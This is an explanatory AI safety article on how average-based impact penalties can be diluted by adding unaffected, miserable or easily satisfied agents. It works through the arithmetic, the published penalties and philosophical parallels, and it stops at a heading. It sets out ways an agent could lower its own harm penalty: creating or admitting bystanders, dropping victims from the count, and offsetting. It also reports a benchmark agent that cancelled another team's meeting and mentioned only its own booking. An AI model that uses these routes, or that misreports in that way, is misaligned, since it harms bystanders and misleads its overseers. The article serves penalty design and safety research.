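# How adding unaffected agents dilutes harm in AI penalties that average over bystanders

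## Penalties that average harm over bystanders

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an AI system's reward when its actions change the surroundings in ways that its task did not require. Some proposals calculate this penalty from the losses of other people and agents who share the environment, and some of those use the average loss. Including more unaffected agents lowers the average, so the system can receive a smaller penalty for the same damage.

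A side effect is a change that the task did not require. The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room and breaks a vase in its path. The problem is clearest in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. If the reward depends only on reaching the far side of the room, the vase has no value to the agent, and going around it takes extra time. Dario Amodei and colleagues named side effects as an open problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and wrote that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

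Adding the missing prohibitions to the reward one by one, after each accident, is slow and still misses the side effects that nobody foresaw. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare this approach to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action does not change. Hard constraints forbid too much. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

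### Baseline, penalty weight and loss

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the omelette to argue for a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the task reward, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that results from the action, *s′*ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, and *d* measures how far the result deviates from the baseline. The number λ is the penalty weight (Krakovna and colleagues write β). With a suitable weight the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through the vase and stays below the large reward for the omelette.

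Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, loosely interpret the penalty weight λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be specified. If λ is too small, the penalty doesn't prevent side effects, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. When Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) raised λ in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, their agent eventually stopped moving.

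The baseline is the state with which the designer compares the result of an action, and it is hard to choose. If the baseline is the initial state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removes both incentives, but it can leave the agent with no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues later illustrated this with an agent that opens a door on its way out, letting in a draught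 that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door, and after that it has no reason to close it.

To put other people into the penalty, a designer needs some measure of how well things stand for them. A value function *V* supplies one. It assigns to each state the total reward that an agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted. A bystander is any other agent or person whose fortunes the penalty counts, and a bystander's loss from an action is the drop in expected value below the baseline:

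$$\ell_i=\max\bigl(0,\;V_i(\text{baseline})-V_i(\text{result})\bigr)$$

A bystander who gains has a loss of zero. The gain earns no credit, so it cannot cancel somebody else's loss. For *n* bystanders, an average-loss penalty charges the acting agent, the AI system that pursues the task,

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i .$$

### The reward functions of 2021

Early penalties measured changes in what the acting agent itself could still do, and did not count other people's losses. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) objected to this in *Be Considerate*, quoting a remark from Amodei's paper: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They thought what mattered was harm to the wellbeing or agency of others.

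In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, the workshop version of the work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues tested an agent whose food preparation contaminated the kitchen for the next cook, who had an allergy. When the agent considered only its own ability to cook there again, it spent one extra step on cleaning, but the next cook still could not cook at all. When it considered the next cook's value function, it spent two extra steps on disinfecting, and the next cook lost nothing.

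Their setting has two stages. The acting agent works until it reaches a terminal state, where its episode ends, and only then do the others act, following policies they already have. The acting agent may not know who they are or what they want. It has a finite set 𝒱 of possible value functions and a probability P(*V*) for each one. On reaching the terminal state *s′* it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

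and before that only α₁*r*₁. Here *r*₁ is its own task reward, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent's own reward and the future of others count. The coefficient α₂ does the work of the penalty weight.

The probabilities P(*V*) sum to one, so the last term is an average. If 𝒱 holds one value function for each of ten bystanders, all with equal probability, the term is the mean of their values, and any probability given to an eleventh bystander must come from the other ten. Alamdari and colleagues leave open what the members of 𝒱 represent. Each might belong to a different agent, all might be guesses about a single agent, or 𝒱 might be anything in between.

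At least one illustration in the workshop paper uses one value function per agent, with equal probabilities. Six agents enter a room from different points to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. Under the plain average, the best policy was to leave the doll as close as possible to the majority.

That reward pays the agent for helping as well as for not harming. To isolate harm, Alamdari and colleagues cap each value at its level in the initial state *s*₀, replacing the average with

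$$\sum_{V\in\mathcal V}P(V)\,\min\bigl(V(s'),V(s_0)\bigr).$$

Under the capped version, the best policy was to leave the doll in place, because moving it would have set back agent 6. The paper does not derive the link to the average-loss penalty, but it follows from the identity min(*a*, *b*) = *b* − max(0, *b* − *a*). By this identity, the capped average equals the bystanders' average initial value minus their average loss. The average initial value is constant as long as the set of bystanders does not change. With α₁ and γ both equal to 1, an agent that finishes its task under this reward therefore has the same incentives as an agent under an average-loss penalty with λ = α₂.

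The uncapped average behaves differently when an action helps some people and hurts others. Taking 10 from one bystander and giving 10 to another leaves it unchanged. The same transfer also leaves an average-value penalty unchanged, since that penalty is based on the fall in bystanders' average value. The two penalties agree whenever nobody gains and the set of bystanders stays the same.

For a designer who can tell the other agents apart, Alamdari and colleagues give each agent *i* its own coefficient:

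$$\sum_i \alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

The inner sum is still an average over guesses about what agent *i* wants. The outer sum need not be an average, because the coefficients do not have to add up to one. If they stay fixed when an agent arrives, the newcomer adds a term and every other term keeps its full weight, so the outer sum is a total. If the designer resets every coefficient to 1/*n* at each arrival, it is an average again. The formula alone therefore does not determine which of the two it is. The paper mentions setting the coefficients to compensate for large differences in agents' reward scales, but concedes that appropriate values may be hard to determine.

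They also propose a version that replaces the outer sum with the minimum over agents, so the acting agent's reward depends on whoever ends up worst off. They took the idea from the maximin or "Rawlsian" welfare function in economics. This version does not divide by the number of agents.

### Averages over states and over goals

Averaging was already routine in this literature. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, relative reachability, takes every state of the environment, asks how much harder it has become for the agent to reach that state than it would be from the baseline, and averages the reductions:

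$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

R is the reachability of one state from another. The formula has the same form as an average loss, with states in place of bystanders. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects the size of an effect, because a simpler penalty on irreversible change reached its maximum after one broken vase and was no larger for a hundred.

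Attainable utility preservation, Turner's method, replaces the states with a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals the agent might have had. In the version that Turner and colleagues used in 2020, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{R_i\in\mathcal R}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where *Q*ᵢ is the value, for goal *i*, of taking action *a* and pursuing that goal from then on, and ∅ is doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as drops. Turner and colleagues gave the reason in 2019: an agent that dodges its own shutdown becomes better able to reach its goals, and a penalty on drops alone would let that pass.

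In both methods, the agent cannot change the denominator. The designer supplies the auxiliary set before training (by default, thirty random functions in the 2019 experiments and one in 2020), and the list of states comes with the designer's model of the environment. Although the agent can ruin its chances of reaching a state, it cannot add one to the list. Bystanders, by contrast, are part of the environment the agent acts in, and their number can change.

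### Why designers divide

The practical reason to use an average is that λ is hard to choose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the lack of a principled way to choose it among the main limitations of attainable utility preservation. It proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that here bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A designer who has found a workable λ for a house with three residents would like to reuse it in an office of three hundred people. If the penalty were a total, it would be a hundred times as large in the office for the same disturbance to each person, and the agent might never act.

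Results with normalised penalties support this. The 2019 version of attainable utility preservation divides the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals under inaction, not by their number, but the purpose is similar. Turner and colleagues found the same threshold in every environment, even though the goals were random. An agent with λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its target.

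In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give the same kind of reason for the scoring rule of SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent should leave existing patterns of green cells alone. The score divides the disturbance by the number of green cells that would have been there without the agent, so that results can be compared across boards that differ in size or crowding. Destroying every green cell scores 1 on a board of any size. In their worked example, an agent that wrecks one structure on a board with seven green cells scores 4/7. The score is used to evaluate the agent, which does not train against it.

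The other reason to average is uncertainty. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 approach, the agent will receive one more task after the current one but does not know which, so its auxiliary reward is the expected value over all possible goals, each with probability 1/|𝒮|. The mean is the natural choice for a single unknown task because the weights are probabilities. Alamdari and colleagues show that, without discounting, the basic form of this reward is a special case of their own.

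Uncertainty justifies averaging over possibilities when only one of them will come true, but bystanders all exist at once. If an action is certain to harm two of ten bystanders, two people suffer harm, and dividing by ten is a decision about how to compare groups of different sizes. Using P(*V*) for both situations makes it easy to carry the average over to bystanders, where it needs some other defence.

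### Shared environments since 2024

The penalties above date from 2018 to 2021 and were tested in gridworlds and small games. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) has since presented consideration for others as a way to make AI systems respect a diversity of human values. Most of the newer work on shared environments measures how often agents harm others.

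Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user while a bystander pursued its own goals on the same 5×5 grid. They measured the bystander's empowerment, roughly how much its actions influence what happens next, and compared it with a baseline in which the assistant acts at random. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

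As a first remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. They call the choice of weights non-trivial and expect difficulty scaling the method to several bystanders. The experiment had only one bystander, so the total and the average of bystanders' losses were the same number, and the results don't help in choosing between them.

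*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents, run on 17 models, tasks that needed a resource another task already held. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it and reported only that the booking had gone through. Instructing agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced this behaviour but did not end it. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals. Both benchmarks record what agents do to others, but neither addresses how a penalty should add up the damage.

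### Ten bystanders and a shortcut

In a hypothetical case, an acting agent shares its environment with ten bystanders. The initial state is the baseline, and each bystander has an expected value of 60 in it. The agent can finish its task by the ordinary route, which affects no bystanders, or by a shortcut that is worth 5 more to it. The shortcut lowers the expected value of two bystanders by 50 each and does not affect the other eight.

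| | Ordinary route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Extra task reward | 0 | 5 |
| Bystanders' values | ten at 60 | eight at 60, two at 10 |
| Total loss | 0 | 100 |
| Average loss | 0 | 10 |
| Net result with λ = 1 | 0 | −5 |

With λ = 1, the average-loss penalty for the shortcut is 10, twice what the agent gains, so the ordinary route is better. The capped reward of 2021 also favors the ordinary route. With all its coefficients at 1, the bystanders contribute 60 after the ordinary route and 50 after the shortcut, and the agent's extra 5 does not offset that loss of 10. With these ten bystanders, the shortcut would score higher under the average-loss penalty only if λ were below 0.5.

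Averaging also lets the designer keep the same λ when total harm grows in proportion to the number of bystanders. Suppose the environment held a hundred bystanders and the shortcut made twenty of them lose 50 each. The total loss would be 1,000, but the average would still be 10, so the same λ would rule the shortcut out.

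## What dilution is and which agents cause it

With a hundred bystanders, the average loss from the shortcut stayed at 10 because the harm had grown in proportion to the group. If the group grows and the harm doesn't, the average falls. Suppose ninety agents whom the shortcut doesn't affect join the original ten. The same two bystanders still lose 50 each, for a total of 100, but the average loss is now 1. With λ = 1, the penalty drops from 10 to 1, which is less than the 5 that the shortcut is worth to the acting agent.

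Dilution occurs when an average-based penalty falls because there are more bystanders, not because anyone is harmed less. The literature on side effects does not appear to discuss it, so the formulas below come from arithmetic on the average-loss penalty, not from published results.

### The formula

Let *n* bystanders have an average loss of L̄, which makes their total loss *n*L̄. Now *m* newcomers join and each of them loses ℓ, while the original bystanders lose exactly what they lost before. The total loss becomes *n*L̄ + *m*ℓ, and the number of bystanders becomes *n* + *m*. Subtracting the new average from the old one gives the fall:

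$$\bar L-\frac{n\bar L+m\ell}{n+m}=\frac{(n+m)\bar L-n\bar L-m\ell}{n+m}=\frac{m(\bar L-\ell)}{n+m}$$

The penalty falls by λ times this amount. In the example, *n* is 10, L̄ is 10, *m* is 90 and ℓ is 0, so the average falls by 90 × 10 / 100 = 9.

Newcomers lower the penalty whenever their loss ℓ is less than the current average L̄, even if the action harms them. If the ninety newcomers lose 9 each, the total loss rises about ninefold, from 100 to 910, but the average falls from 10 to 9.1, so the acting agent's penalty falls by 9%.

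Adding *m* agents who lose nothing to a group of *n* shrinks the average loss to *n*/(*n* + *m*) of its old value. If ten agents have an average loss of 10, adding ten unaffected agents halves it to 5, and adding ten more lowers it to 3.3. The average keeps falling as more unaffected agents are added, but it never reaches zero.

Poverty measures can be diluted in the same way. The poverty gap index adds up how far each poor person falls short of the poverty line, then divides by the size of the whole population and by the line. People above the line add nothing to the sum but increase the population, so adding them lowers the index. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, proposed the axiom that merely adding a person who is not poor should not decrease poverty. Several standard indexes violate it. In one of her examples, two of six people are poor. A third person then falls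 below the line, and two people who can meet their needs join the population. The Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index, a more elaborate measure, falls from 0.4166 to 0.3710. Without the two newcomers, it would have risen to 0.4652.

### Three ways to lose nothing

An unaffected agent is a bystander that is included in the average but loses nothing from the action. This may be because the action cannot reach it, because it gets what it wants anyway, or because it already had nothing to lose.

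In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, a robot, Alice and Bob all want to get to an exit, and the shortest path runs through Alice's garden. If the robot tramples the flowers, Alice loses 20 and Bob loses nothing. If the penalty were an average over bystanders, Bob's presence would reduce it from 20 to 10, and nineteen agents like him would reduce it to 1. In the original example, Alice has her own fixed coefficient, so adding such agents would not reduce the penalty. When that coefficient is large enough, the robot fences the garden, and Bob has to walk the long way round. Bob is unaffected by the trampling but affected by the fence, so whether an agent is unaffected depends on the action.

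An easily satisfied agent can be well within reach and still lose nothing, because nearly every state that the acting agent could bring about meets its goals. Take a cleaning robot that only wants a charged battery and can use any socket. If the acting agent occupies the socket it was using, it moves to the next one. (Under an average-value penalty, it also matters how high such an agent's own value is.)

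An agent has nothing left to lose when it is already at the lowest value the scale allows. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example, using a measure of harm close to the loss used here, with a default action as the baseline. Half of the patients would die without treatment. A drug cures 80% of those who take it and kills the other 20%. If only survival counts, the expected harm is 0.1 per patient, because half would have lived and the drug kills a fifth of those. Patients who would have died anyway add nothing. Suppose a doctor gives the same drug to a sicker group, nine-tenths of whom would die untreated. If it still kills a fifth of those who would have lived, the expected harm drops to 0.02 per patient, although the drug is no safer for anyone who would have survived without it.

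### Creating agents who are as badly off as possible

In a harder case, the acting agent creates newcomers who are already in the worst possible state. Suppose the lowest possible value is 0, and the agent creates ninety bystanders at 0 before it takes the shortcut. The shortcut cannot make them worse off, so each has a loss of zero and the average loss is 1. The penalty is nine-tenths lower than it would be without them, just as it is with ninety contented newcomers at 60.

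Whether creating newcomers registers a loss depends on the baseline, where someone who does not exist has no obvious value. If the designer assigns nonexistence the value 0, or starts comparing newcomers only after they exist, creating them registers no loss. If the designer assigns nonexistence the value 60, each newcomer has a loss of 60, and the average after the shortcut is 55. That blocks the manoeuvre, but it also registers a loss of 10 for creating somebody whose value is 50, who may be doing quite well.

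The capped reward of 2021 handles this case better because it subtracts the average loss from the average initial value, which newcomers also change. If the designer gives the ninety newcomers an initial value of 0, creating them lowers the capped average from 60 to 6, a large deduction that the average-loss penalty does not make. Once they exist, however, the shortcut lowers the capped average only from 6 to 5, whereas without them it would fall from 60 to 50. The capped reward therefore discourages the agent from creating miserable bystanders, but it does not stop those bystanders from diluting the penalty for later harm.

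### Creating agents and admitting them

Creation brings a new agent into existence, for example when the acting agent launches copies of a program, while admission brings an existing agent into the count. Admitted agents already have a value in the baseline, so the designer doesn't have to decide what nonexistence is worth for them. If ninety agents at 0 have always lived outside the gate, admitting them dilutes an average-loss penalty whatever the designer decides about nonexistence.

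Opening a gate changes the world by letting people in, and the acting agent's actions may then affect them. If they lose something as a result, ℓ is above zero. Widening the area that the penalty covers changes only the list of bystanders. The acting agent can do this only if the list depends on something it controls, such as the range of its sensors. Otherwise the designer or an operator makes the change, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

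Dilution is a known problem in compiling statistics. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who argues that violence has declined over history, generally divides the deaths in an atrocity by the world's population at the time. One reason he gives in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* is that there is "too much latitude" in choosing between the city, the country and the continent. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Justice Guidance Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), since withdrawn, told US federal agencies to choose a geographic unit that would not "artificially dilute or inflate" the affected minority population.

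If the average counted everyone on Earth from the start, no more people could be added later, though other agents might be. The penalty would also be useless in the example, because a total loss of 100 spread over eight billion bystanders averages 0.0000000125.

### Incidental growth and deliberate dilution

The group can also grow without anyone planning to dilute the penalty. Ninety people might move into a new block next door, or the acting agent might open the gate for a delivery and also let in visitors. In both cases the penalty for the shortcut falls to 1, just as it would if the agent had opened the gate to dilute it.

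Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate these cases with a behavioural test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

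In the gate example, suppose the ninety visitors would come in even if the agent left the gate shut. If leaving it shut would then suit the agent just as well, it opened the gate to enlarge the group. If it would still open the gate for the delivery, the larger group was incidental. An agent can also have both reasons, and both results are intended under a refined version of the test if leaving the gate shut would be just as good for the agent only when both were guaranteed.

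A learning system can acquire such behaviour without anyone programming it in. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick it up at above-chance levels given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way.

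In the simplest tests, ordinary learning algorithms did not pursue the incentive. Adding population-based training, an outer loop that repeatedly replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, often led them to pursue it, even though the measure of performance stayed the same. In a simulated news feed, it also produced larger changes in the user base for the same level of performance. These experiments had no bystanders and no harm penalty, so they are evidence about dilution only by analogy. They suggest that whether an agent will dilute a penalty depends on the training method as well as the penalty's formula.

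Krueger and colleagues add that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally. A designer could remove every incentive to enlarge the group, and the penalty would still be diluted once people moved into the block next door.

### Removal, compensation and offsetting

Several other changes can lower an average-based penalty after a harm. The table applies them to the shortcut.

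| After the shortcut | Bystanders counted | Total loss | Average loss | The two harmed bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 10 | 100 | 10 | lose 50 each |
| Ninety unaffected agents join | 100 | 100 | 1 | lose 50 each |
| The two drop out of the count | 8 | 0 | 0 | lose 50 each |
| The two receive full compensation | 10 | 0 | 0 | lose nothing |
| The other eight gain 12.5 each | 10 | 100 | 10 | lose 50 each |

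Removing the victims from the count is more effective than dilution because it can bring the average to zero. It can also happen unintentionally. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a simulated classifier that is repeatedly retrained to minimise average error on users who are more likely to leave when it serves them badly. The users start as two groups of equal size, and the classifier is similarly accurate for both. One group then loses a few members by chance, so the retrained classifier fits the other group better and this one worse, and more of its members leave. After 500 rounds, the shrinking group has almost disappeared from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds a similar self-reinforcing loop when users leave because of low accuracy.

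Compensation lowers the penalty by reducing the harm itself, so it isn't dilution. If the two bystanders get back everything they lost, the lower penalty is correct.

Offsetting means doing unrelated good to other people. It leaves the average-loss penalty at 10 but reduces an average-value penalty to zero, since eight gains of 12.5 cancel two losses of 50. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that agents that maximise expected utility are indifferent when harm and benefit rise by the same amount. Alamdari and colleagues suspected that even their capped reward might allow an agent to cause harm and do "just enough good to counterbalance" it. This could happen, for example, if a single value function represents several people together, which their definition permits. Unlike offsetting, dilution doesn't require anyone to gain, as the ninety agents at 0 show.

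### Whether a larger society makes the harm smaller

One could object that the lower penalty is right, because two victims in a hundred are a smaller social problem than two in ten. Pinker defends using proportions in Sam Harris' *Q&A with Steven Pinker*. He argues that a larger population contains more potential murderers, so if the number of victims stays the same, something important must have changed to let the extra people grow up free of violence. He also argues that counting absolute numbers would have absurd results, such as favouring halving the population.

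S. Subramanian makes a related case for proportions in the International Poverty Centre's *Headcount Poverty Comparisons* (2005). Unlike the absolute number of poor people, the share of people who are poor reflects the chance of meeting a poor person. The two measures can move in opposite directions. At a poverty line of $2.15 a day, adjusted for purchasing power, the share of the world's population in poverty fell from 66.7% to 52.9% between 1981 and 1991, while the number of poor people rose from 2,450 million to 2,735 million.

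Subramanian also gives the main argument on the other side. In a society of two people, one of whom is poor, the poverty rate is 50%. If three people above the poverty line join, the rate falls to 20%, though nothing has changed for the poor person. Subramanian cites the philosopher John Broome's principle that if a question concerns only certain people, one should compare states of affairs only by their interests. For a penalty on harm, those are the people the action harms. In the example, both of them still lose 50 when the ninety newcomers arrive, and nobody else's situation has changed in a way that makes up for it.

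Pinker's first argument does not apply here either. The extra people in his history faced the same dangers as everyone else, so their safety is evidence that life had become less dangerous. Adding agents that the shortcut could never have affected provides no such evidence.

Hassoun accepts that proportions measure real things, such as how easily a society could relieve its poverty, and that someone choosing a society without knowing their place in it might reasonably prefer the one with the smaller share of poor people. But she separates these questions from how much poverty there is. The same distinction applies to the penalty. A society of a hundred may look after two victims more easily than a society of ten, but the acting agent has done the same damage in both.

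The objection is right about one kind of case. Suppose the shortcut harms two of the bystanders present, chosen at random. With ten bystanders, each has a one-in-five chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 10. With a hundred, each has a one-in-fifty chance, an expected loss of 1. The original ten are now safer, so their situation has changed. But the newcomers are affected, because they bear 90 of the total expected loss of 100.

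## Agents whose goals are easily satisfied

An easily satisfied agent can meet its goals in almost any state, so it dilutes the penalty for almost every kind of harm. An agent who is out of reach does this only for harms that don't extend to it.

Suppose ninety people live across a river from the original ten bystanders. The shortcut doesn't affect the ninety, but they drink the same water as the ten. Now suppose that ninety cleaning robots that want only a charged battery are there instead. The table gives the average loss from three different harms.

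| Harm | Ten bystanders alone | With ninety people across the river | With ninety robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: two of the ten lose 50 each | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Polluted water: every person loses 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Power cut: every person loses 10, every robot 60 | 10 | 10 | 55 |

Including the people across the river in the average lowers the penalty for the shortcut but not for the pollution. Including the robots lowers both penalties by nine-tenths, and would do the same for noise, theft or a trampled garden. Only a power cut affects the robots, and including them raises the penalty for that action.

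An agent is easily satisfied if its value function is nearly constant across the states that the acting agent can reach. The extreme case is an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in every state, so nothing the acting agent does to the environment can lower it.

### Shrinking the penalty and erasing it

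An average-value penalty, unlike an average-loss penalty, depends on how high such an agent's value is. It charges

$$\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\bar V_0-\bar V_1\bigr)$$

where V̄₀ is the bystanders' average value in the baseline and V̄₁ is their average in the result. The shortcut takes the average of the ten bystanders from 60 to 50. If three newcomers with a value of 100 join them, the thirteen have an average of (500 + 300)/13, or about 61.5. That is above 60, so the penalty disappears, although two people have still lost 50 each.

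| Newcomers at 100 | Average-loss penalty (λ = 1) | Average value | Average-value penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 61.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | 95 | 0 |

In general, *m* newcomers with value *v* erase the penalty for a harm to *n* bystanders if

$$m\,(v-\bar V_0)\;\ge\; n\,(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)$$

where V̄₁ is the average of the original bystanders after the harm. The right-hand side is the amount that the original bystanders have lost between them, here 100. Each newcomer at 100 covers 40 of it, the distance between its own value and the old average, so it takes two and a half newcomers and in practice three. Newcomers at exactly 60 cover nothing. They shrink the penalty just as they would shrink an average loss, but no number of them removes it.

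Fifteen newcomers at 100 each offset a loss of 600, which is the original ten agents' total. The acting agent could therefore reduce all ten to 0 and the average would still be 60. For the same harm, an average-loss penalty with the same λ of 1 would be 24.

The penalty is erased only if the newcomers are absent from the baseline. If the three had been there from the start, the average would have fallen from 69.2 to 61.5, a drop of 7.7, which equals the average loss. A baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that step gives similar protection, because an agent that brings in the newcomers at one step and takes the shortcut at the next is penalized for the fall from 69.2. To avoid any penalty, it would need a single action that did both, such as clearing two people's workshop to install three new machines.

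The cut-off at zero also matters. The uncapped 2021 reward has no cut-off, because it increases with the average. If its designer spread the probabilities equally over everyone present and set all coefficients to 1, the bystanders would contribute 69.2 with three newcomers and no shortcut, and 61.5 with the shortcut. The agent would still lose 7.7 by taking the shortcut, more than the 5 it would gain. The average-value penalty is zero in both cases.

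### How the scale decides who looks satisfied

Comparing a newcomer's value of 100 with a bystander's value of 60 assumes that both are measured on the same scale. Alamdari and colleagues call differences in reward scale a classic philosophical problem. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten does not change what it prefers or how it should act, so a designer cannot find the right scale by watching the agent.

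The choice of reward units can still determine who is harmed. In one of their experiments, two agents need the only key to a factory. The acting agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key once its caring coefficient for the other exceeds 1/90. If the designer had recorded the second agent's rewards in units a hundred times as large, the saving would be 0.9, and an acting agent with a coefficient of 1 would keep the key.

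Averages over many bystanders have the same weakness. Suppose ninety newcomers have values that run from 0 to 1, while the other people's values run from 0 to 100. If the shortcut ruins all ninety newcomers and also hurts the original two, the total loss is 190 and the average is 1.9. The ninety ruined agents therefore dilute the penalty almost as much as ninety unaffected ones would. If the newcomers' values also ran from 0 to 100, the average would be 91.

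If the newcomers really do lose nothing, rescaling their values affects an average-value penalty but not an average-loss one, because their losses remain zero. Dividing the three newcomers' values by ten would put them at 10 instead of 100. The average value after the shortcut would then be 40.8, and the average-value penalty would be 19.2 instead of zero.

As a remedy, rescaling every agent's values so that its worst reachable state counts as 0 and its best as 100 works badly for agents whose goals are easily satisfied. If a robot's value varies only between 99.9 and 100, rescaling would turn the 0.1 it loses when someone takes its preferred socket into a loss of 100. If the robot's value never varies, there is no range to rescale.

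### Desires created so that they can be satisfied

Philosophers have met a similar problem in judging how well a single life goes. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such theories need a principle for combining desires, and that trivially satisfied desires cause trouble for them. If the principle is the share of desires satisfied, for instance, trivial desires can offset a real loss. A person with six of her ten desires satisfied has a share of 60%, which falls to 50% when a burglary frustrates one of the six. If she then acquires three new desires, that the sun should rise, that water should be wet and that two and two should make four, eight of her thirteen desires are satisfied. Her share is now 61.5%, higher than before the burglary.

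Adding desires up instead of averaging them doesn't solve this. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, considers theories that add a positive number for each satisfied desire and a negative one for each frustrated desire, with stronger desires counting for more. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would hurt. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is weaker than the cravings, which are satisfied every day. The sum therefore rises, so these theories imply that the injection benefits you, which Parfit finds implausible.

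Ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. As Parfit points out, someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for the agony to stop, and that desire surely counts. Parfit instead considers only preferences about a whole life, or about a part of it considered as a whole. On this view, the injection does not benefit you, because you would prefer a life without the addiction. This approach is harder to apply to a newly created agent, which had no earlier view about what sort of life to lead.

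Christoph Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having the preference at all are equally good. He calls this view antifrustrationism. In one of his examples, somebody paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. He doubts that this does Kate any good.

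Peter Singer (2011) reaches a similar position in *Taking Life*, an excerpt from his *Practical Ethics*. He observes that people don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compares an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so creating a preference and then satisfying it is neutral. Creating one that will go unsatisfied is bad, which would explain why it seems wrong to have a child who is bound to be miserable but not obligatory to have one who would be happy.

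Whether this view rules out dilution depends on how the designer combines the debits. Let 100 stand for complete satisfaction, and let each bystander's debit be the distance below it. The ten bystanders begin with debits of 40 each, or 400 in all, and the shortcut raises the total to 500. Three newcomers at 100 have no debits, so the total stays at 500 and still reflects the harm. The average debit rises from 40 to 50 with the shortcut, then drops to about 38.5 when the newcomers arrive, which is lower than before the harm even though the view gives no credit for the newcomers' satisfaction.

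### The case for counting satisfied newcomers as a good

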